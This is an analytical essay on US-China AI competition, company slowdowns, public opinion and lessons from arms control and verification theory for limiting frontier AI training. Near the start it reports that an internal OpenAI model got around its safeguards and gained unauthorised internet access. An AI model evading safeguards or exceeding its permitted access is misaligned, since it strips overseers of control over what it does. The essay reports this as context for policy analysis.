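David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied to Amodei's essay by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to control.

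Both companies have at least partly met that challenge. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research better models. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

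Such delays are better evidence than endorsements, but these have been short. OpenAI also had a security failure to deal with, so it might have stopped regardless of what its rivals were doing. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its decision, so its delay is the more informative of the two.

Anthropic also has the most to gain if everyone slows down. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. A leader that wanted to keep its lead would say much the same as one that was afraid. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that the companies may have seen voluntary restraint as their only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by someone else.

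Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's October figures. Most of this spending does not commit them to any particular training run, because data centres also serve customers. But it has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web, and that adds to the pressure on them to bring in revenue.

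Google DeepMind also released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. All four came out after Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace. But before September the company had probably already trained much of what it released, so its 2027 models will be a better test of whether it acts on what he said.

Role-playing exercises give a reason for caution about what companies tell governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which people play American and Chinese leaders and technology companies. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Because they were acting, this shows what people expect of companies more than what the companies want.

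### American companies without China

Competition among American companies would very probably continue if China dropped out, because it began before China was an important rival. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to be built anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and they founded OpenAI that December.

The top three models in November 2026 also came from American companies, which compete with one another for customers, researchers and investors. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. Like states, each company may also trust its own safety work more than its rivals' and so want to stay ahead. Amodei comes close to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how.

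If American AI companies all wanted to slow down, competition law may still treat an agreement between them as collusion. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that they can coordinate. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators. Companies can do this without an agreement, and others can see it.

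Without China, the US government could solve the problem by imposing the same limit on every company. China therefore matters more to the government's choice than to the companies' rivalry. In the role-playing games, too, players usually cooperated only when a government intervened.

### What voters want

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or more carefully. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites the Pew and Yahoo News/YouGov polls in the table. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 YouGov poll and the superintelligence poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the institute's result. The table paraphrases the questions.

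| Date | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will cause human extinction? | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| Spring 2025 | Gallup | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Should superintelligence wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable? | 64% yes |
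| October 2025 | Yahoo News/YouGov | How likely is AI to "destroy humanity" someday? | 53% at least somewhat likely |
| February 2026 | Pew | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |

None of these questions mentions what China would do. A voter who wants AI to slow down might want that in any case (harmony) or only if China slows down too (assurance). In the Gallup survey, nearly 80% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many Americans want both safety rules and a lead. To find out which matters more to them, pollsters would have to ask whether the United States should slow down if China did not, and whether it should if inspectors could confirm that China had.

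Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow down. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

AI was a newly prominent issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These complaints would be just as strong if China had no AI industry. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups did badly and groups favouring safety did well.

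Some legislators want to go much further than the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and strong legislation is more likely than before but would still need Trump's signature. American policy could change even if the rival does not, as happened with binary chemical weapons in the 1980s.

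### Is there really a race?

The evidence above allows at least four readings, some of which are compatible. The simplest is that two states are racing for a decisive advantage. Trump's statements, the chip controls and Amodei's limit on slowing down all support it. But the United States sells China good chips and China buys few of them, which would be odd if both governments believed the winner would take everything. Private companies also provide most of the money, and neither government is known to have begun anything like the Manhattan Project.

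Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the supposed race to superintelligence had little basis in Chinese policy, and that people in the United States used the story to resist regulation and win support for their own projects. If he is right, people should bring up China whenever someone proposes new rules, and they do. Sacks and others did so on the day Amodei's essay came out, and the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had earlier warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

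The argument about China could still be true, even though it is convenient. Amodei also makes it while asking for regulation, and Alibaba's plans are real. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is stronger for the Chinese government, whose plans still emphasise adoption, than for Chinese companies.

A false story about an arms race could also start a real one. If American talk of dominance lowered China's trust too far, China would speed up even if it preferred mutual restraint, and Washington would then have the evidence of a race that it had lacked.

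Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND offered a third reading in *The Real AI Race* (2025). They argued that the United States and China compete in several ways at once, including over who builds the best models, who uses AI most in the economy and the armed forces, and whose technology other countries adopt. This reading best fits the events of November 2026, when Washington tightened its chip rules and agreed with Beijing on human control of military decisions in the same week. It also fits China's weak interest in the H200, since domestic chips would help China more in a long contest over industry than in a sprint to AGI.

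The drawback of seeing AI competition as a mixture of races is that almost any behaviour fits some mixture. This reading also doesn't identify which game is being played at the frontier, where the danger is greatest. Limits there would be harder to agree on if every race used the same chips and models, because a country that gave up a large training run might also be giving up medicines, exports and weapons.

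The last possibility is deadlock, in which leaders want AI for growth and power and would reject a mutual slowdown even if they could verify it. Trump's wish to leave AI where it is, his claim that Xi agrees and both leaders' refusal to slow down suggest deadlock. But as far as is publicly known, neither government has offered the other a verifiable limit on frontier training. The leaders have so far been refusing American executives and legislators, who could not promise anything on China's behalf. In 1955, by contrast, American officials had a Soviet offer and had to decide whether they wanted it.

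The two leaders' public statements can't settle the matter, for the same reason that Cold War surveys couldn't. Trump has reason to sound uninterested in limits because he wants investment and a strong bargaining position, while Xi has reason to sound cooperative because he wants chips and time. Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest or when the speaker gives something up to back them. Anthropic's delay meets the second test to some extent, but little that either government has said about limits meets either one.

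If Trump's position is deadlock, it may reflect his view of the risk more than his goals. He and Amodei both want the United States to lead, but Trump calls the danger a hoax and Amodei puts its probability above 10%. In the formal models, that difference alone can determine whether the game is deadlock or an assurance game. Another serious incident could therefore change American policy faster than a change in China's behaviour would. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where either could make an offer that would test the other's preferences.

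## What separated restraint from racing, and where AI falls

The United States gave up biological weapons even though nobody could check whether the Soviet Union had done the same, while both countries built thousands of missiles that satellites could count. So ease of inspection can't explain restraint by itself. The table compares other features that might. The weapons columns describe the periods when governments made their main decisions, and the last column describes AI in late 2026.

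| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | Anti-satellite | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value to the strongest state | Very high | Low | Low by 1990 | Moderate, later low | High and growing |
| Gain from having it alone | Very large | Small for the US, larger for the USSR | Large only against a weak enemy | Moderate | Disputed, possibly decisive |
| Harm to the owner | Small unless there is a war | Small, mostly political | Moderate, slows its own troops | Debris, worst for the US | Disputed, possibly catastrophic |
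| Ease of verification | Missiles easy, warheads hard | Very hard | Hard, but possible with inspectors | Tests easy, weapons hard | Large sites easy to find, their use hard to check, algorithms harder still |
| Overlap with civilian use | Narrow | Very wide | Wide in industry, narrow in armies | Wide | Almost complete |
| Capable states | 3 in 1955, 9 now | Potentially dozens | Potentially dozens, 8 declared stocks | 4 have hit satellites | 2 at the frontier |
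| Supporters at home | Joint Chiefs | Soviet generals and biologists | US Army, Reagan | US Air Force, Reagan | Developers, investors, both governments |
| Opponents at home | Stassen, in part | Almost every US agency | About half of Congress | Congress in 1985–88 | Many voters, some legislators and executives |
| Game that fits each side | US in 1955: probably deadlock. USSR in 1955: unclear. Both in the 1980s: perhaps assurance, misread | US: harmony. USSR: deadlock or prisoner's dilemma | Britain and Germany: assurance. US after 1991: close to harmony | US after 1988: harmony. Russia in 2021: prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Washington: perhaps deadlock. Beijing: unclear. US companies: harmony for short delays, assurance for long ones |

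The strongest state usually gave up a weapon when it had another that could do the same job. Hydrogen bombs made biological weapons redundant for the United States, and high explosives did most of what gas could do. Advanced AI has no substitute like this. It can find flaws in an enemy's software, sort intelligence and help design other weapons. It also strengthens the economy that pays for the army.

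It is less certain how much a state would gain if it alone had the best AI. A state with a long lead might be able to disarm its rivals, but a lead is worth much less if rivals can copy the leader's AI within months by training on its outputs.

Anti-satellite weapons, because of their debris, are the closest precedent for a weapon that harms its owner in peacetime. Radars can count the fragments, so governments had some shared evidence of how bad the debris was. Nobody has seen the worst harm that people fear from AI, and opinions of the risk range from Trump's "hoax" to Amodei's 10% or more.

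Civilian and military uses of AI overlap almost completely, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. Only American and Chinese developers are at or near the frontier, and having so few capable states favours arms control. But Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a working agreement would also need the other countries that host chips and cloud services.

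AI also has stronger commercial backing than any of the weapons. The American chemical industry could support a ban on chemical weapons because it did not depend on them for income. Limits on AI would restrict its developers' main product. Even so, several of their chief executives have asked for a slower pace, and most voters want one.

The games in the AI column are the least certain entries. The entries for the two governments rest mainly on public statements and plans, because neither is known to have received a verifiable offer. The entry for companies follows Amodei's reasoning about their lead over China.

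AI thus has something like the military value of nuclear weapons and biotechnology's overlap with civilian use, a combination that none of the earlier weapons had. Two theories of verification help explain why it is so awkward.

### The cost of being inspected

Two rivals could often save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer. A state can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors look everywhere, but the inspectors then also learn where the state is weak.

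In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may respond. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects it if it has not yet succeeded. Success gains the cheat G, the programme costs k, and being found out loses the cheat the benefits of the deal, V. A finished weapon also reveals the cheating. Leaving out the small discount for waiting a period, the state keeps its word if

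[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ λG − k.

Suppose V = 20, G = 60 and k = 1. If λ is 10%, the other state needs a 17% chance of detecting an unfinished programme. If λ is 20%, it needs a 44% chance. A weapon that a state can finish quickly therefore requires closer inspection, which makes limits on AI harder to maintain if AGI is near.

More access raises τ, but it may also help the inspecting state plan an attack or win an arms race. A deal is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the other state would see the cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal.

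That result partly answers Aschenbrenner's worry that countries could too easily break out of an AI agreement. But the result assumes that the agreement does not slow the other side's response. A country that had broken up its research teams to comply might need months to restart.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The office that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA was trying to overthrow him and had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

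Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because France would have discovered how weak they were. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspections because battleships took years to build and spies could count them.

In the talks that led to the INF Treaty of 1987, American negotiators found a technical way to reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. They proposed a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

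The theory works less well when one side does not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to an agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. That may be true of a state, but the Soviet biologists who wanted research money gained from the spending that an agreement would have saved.

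Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic disputes over arms control are hard to settle only because the trade-off is usually severe. But Congress fought for years over whether to make binary nerve gas, a decision that required no foreign inspectors. Vaynman later gave domestic politics a larger role in her 2026 book, which argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

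### When the technology allows a limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the trade-off to two features of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely armies and the economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets an inspector would come across. The table gives the paper's main examples.

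| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: limits that need intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: a "dead zone" where limits usually fail |

They tested this on 24 technologies, counting some more than once because the technology had changed. Missiles, for example, moved from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers could not agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as nuclear missiles. A few years later the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, and Washington stopped asking for inspections.

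Chemical weapons did not fit neatly into either category, since few soldiers used them but the chemical industry supplied the whole economy. The industry accepted inspectors because it was used to regulation and had few secrets left that would help a competitor. Biotechnology companies had many more such secrets and strongly opposed inspections.

Space technology moved the other way, into the dead zone. In the anti-satellite talks of 1978–79, the Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, and the United States could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections might reveal too much. The verification problem was real, but it was also convenient for the administration, which wanted an anti-satellite weapon.

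Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too. Its purpose would be hidden in software, and inspectors who read the software could learn about many other systems. They suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of whether they possess them, as the American pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests does. But under such limits, other states can respond only after the damage is done, which is tolerable for a cloud of debris but not for an ASI that has escaped control.

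### What inspectors could see of AI

Training a frontier AI model leaves physical traces because it needs thousands of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain, along with power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Satellite images can show a very large data centre but not what its chips are computing. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

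An inspector checking a limit on AI training might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. So governments may want to share less as monitoring tools improve.

Algorithms leave almost no physical trace. A researcher can discover a more efficient training method with a modest number of chips, or carry it to another company in their head. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers without retraining it, by letting it compute for longer. A rule about large clusters would miss both kinds of improvement.

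*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what states declare and making sure they have declared everything. It describes six kinds of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Each could in principle support an agreement alone, and using several would make cheating harder.

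Only some of this would work today. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods can probably be evaded until researchers solve several problems and build the equipment. The proposals from Baker and colleagues all concern thousands of chips running for months, so they would not catch small experiments.

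Other studies have similar gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates and fences of data centres as highly feasible within two years, which would help inspectors keep count of the chips inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers raw evidence of how a known cluster uses its chips, but does not try to find hidden clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how to track specialised AI chips, but leaves out consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors and all legal and commercial objections.

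Two willing governments could soon start counting chips at large sites, watching the gates and interviewing staff, but they could not yet prove to a determined rival what every chip had computed.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that ease the trade-off, but each has a weakness here. A neutral inspectorate could keep each side's secrets from the other, but the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, so states have an obvious reason to distrust one. Better sensors reduce the need for visits, but they also collect more secrets. Open societies are easier to check from outside, but that helps China watch the United States more than it helps the United States watch China.

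### Would an ASI project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. They argue that ASI is different because an ASI project would need the largest data centres and would play no part in the economy until it succeeded. That would put ASI alongside long-range missiles, in the category most favourable to arms control.

Their argument shows that the project would be visible, but not that inspectors could tell it apart from other AI projects. A few companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so one more enormous building would not reveal a bid for ASI. The early stages would look like ordinary commercial development, because developers sell their most advanced models. Switching a cluster from permitted to forbidden work could also be as quick as starting a different program. By Vaynman and Volpe's tests, distinguishability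 is low unless ASI turns out to need an unusual machine.

The claim about integration has a similar weakness. ASI is not yet part of the economy, but the chips, buildings and researchers are, and inspectors would have to look at those. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping ASI training away from the computers that run military AI. This is a good idea, much like the sensor in the INF talks, but the separation does not exist yet and would have to be part of an agreement. They also concede in a footnote that control would be harder if training were spread over many sites or needed far less computing power.

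Their claim is therefore most plausible for one enormous training run at a site that already has inspectors, and much weaker for an ASI that develops from many ordinary models and experiments.

### Different limits, different problems

In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides could not agree on a number, so they banned tests everywhere except underground, where telling an explosion from an earthquake might have required an inspection. Daley uses the episode to show that governments decide how much doubt to accept. It also shows that they can change what they limit, and the choice of what to limit matters a great deal for AI.

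| Limit | What inspectors would need to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt to ASI | Every large cluster, and some research | One hidden success could be decisive |
| Cap on the size of training runs | Chip numbers, connections and use at large sites | Better algorithms make permitted runs more powerful |
| Ban on a public practice, such as publishing a dangerous model | Nothing inside the country | Private development continues |
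| Ban on an internal practice, such as AI research without human supervision | Company records and staff | Hard to define, and reveals valuable secrets |

A full halt would make inspection easier because, if all large training is illegal, inspectors don't have to decide whether a particular run is for medicine or for ASI. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that banning all motor vehicles between the wars would have made it easier to check for tanks, at an absurd cost to the economy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would keep existing services running. It provides for continuous checks at declared sites and for slower connections between chips, so that the chips could run a finished model but not train a large new one.

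But a halt also needs the closest monitoring. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs stricter checks than a limit of a hundred, because one hidden bomb matters far more when nobody else has any. A hidden ASI project would likewise matter far more during a halt. If small experiments could lead to ASI, the halt would have to cover research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) begins to study how to check limits on research, and warns that its findings could also help people evade the checks.

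A cap on training runs is the easiest of the broad limits to check, because inspectors need to know how much computing a run uses more than what it is for. But a fixed cap would lose its effect as algorithms improved. If their efficiency doubled each year, a permitted run after three years would achieve what had once taken eight times as much computing. Governments could lower the cap to an eighth of its original level, but they would then have to inspect many more sites. Daley examines a weaker agreement, under which each side could still carry out large runs but would declare them and let the other side monitor them. This would reduce surprise, but not the danger from the runs.

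Bans on a single practice range from very easy to very hard to verify. A foreign government can download a published model and test whether it helps people make biological weapons, but it cannot tell from outside whether an AI system or a person designed last week's experiment in a private laboratory. The practices that raise the most concern about loss of control happen inside laboratories, where bans are hard to verify.

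The game can also depend on which limit is being considered. On the same day that Nixon gave up biological weapons, he kept chemical weapons for retaliation. Similarly, a government might reject a halt to ASI even if everyone else accepted it, but still refrain from publishing dangerous models whatever its rivals did.

### Was restraint possible only because the weapons were of little use?

Sceptics can argue that the successful cases prove little, because governments gave up only what they did not need. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply this doubt to AI. They expect China to sign an agreement in order to slow the United States down and then break it, while American law would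 force American companies to comply.

The objection is strong for biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix suggests that Washington accepted a treaty without inspectors partly because it thought cheating would gain Moscow little. The objection is weaker for the naval treaties, which limited the most powerful warships of the time for more than a decade, and for the INF Treaty, under which both sides destroyed missiles that their armies valued. It is also weaker for gas, which Britain did not use against Germany even though British tests had found that it could be a weapon of great value.

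None of these states gave up anything decisive, however. The naval powers kept their fleets, and the superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. History therefore offers some evidence that countries will accept limits on AI that leave each roughly as strong as its rival, but very little that a state will abandon a weapon it believes would be decisive. A halt to ASI would be new in that respect, unless governments came to see ASI as more dangerous to themselves than useful.

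Dodge and Hochberg also say that limits on AI cannot be verified because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. That is a good argument against policing how people use a model, but it applies less to large training runs. Their alternative, denying China chips, also depends on knowing where the chips are and who is using them, and they admit that current enforcement lets some chips through.

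### Can a game be fitted to any history?

Once the outcome is known, it is easy to choose payoffs that fit it, by assuming that T was high if a state armed or that R was high if it refrained. A treaty does not show which game the states were playing either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments seek agreements for disarmament, stability or advantage, and that Nixon combined these purposes in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

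The two theories of verification are hard to refute because each can count both a failed negotiation and a signed treaty in its favour. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was by what negotiators believed, and in the missile talks those beliefs softened after Gorbachev came to power. His wish for an agreement might explain both the softening and the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe expected agreements on modern biotechnology to fail, but they count the Biological Weapons Convention as moderate support for their theory because it had no inspections.

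A diagnosis is more convincing if it rules something out. For example, the diagnosis that the United States was in a harmony game over biological weapons implied that it would not rebuild its arsenal when it discovered the Soviet programme, and it didn't. The table lists evidence that would count against each of the main diagnoses.

| Fit | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| American deadlock, 1955 | Papers showing that the Joint Chiefs would have accepted the Soviet terms with reliable inspection |
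| Misread assurance game, 1980s | Papers in which either leadership preferred arming alone to mutual restraint |
| American harmony over germs | A secret plan to rearm if Moscow did |
| Soviet deadlock or prisoner's dilemma over germs | Politburo papers showing that leaders would have stopped had they believed Nixon |
| British and German assurance over gas | Plans to use gas first that only fear of retaliation stopped |
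| American two-level game over nerve gas | Votes that followed Soviet production more closely than elections and lobbying |
| American harmony over satellite tests after 1988 | Plans for regular destructive tests that only a lack of money stopped |
| Russian preference for testing alone, 2021 | Evidence that Moscow expected an American test and would otherwise have waited |
| AI as a prisoner's dilemma | A state that keeps to a limit although it could break it without being caught |
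| AI as an assurance game | A state that races after inspectors confirm that its rival has stopped |
| AI as deadlock | A state that makes real sacrifices to get a verifiable mutual limit |
| AI as harmony | A state that ends its own pause because its rival is racing |
| AI as chicken | A state that keeps escalating although it is sure that its rival will not back down |

We can write down the test before seeing the result only for the AI entries. Even then, one observation may not be enough, because a state that resumes training after a pause might have been an assurance player all along or might have changed its mind about the danger in the meantime. The cleanest test would be a verifiable offer that a government must accept or reject when nothing else has changed.
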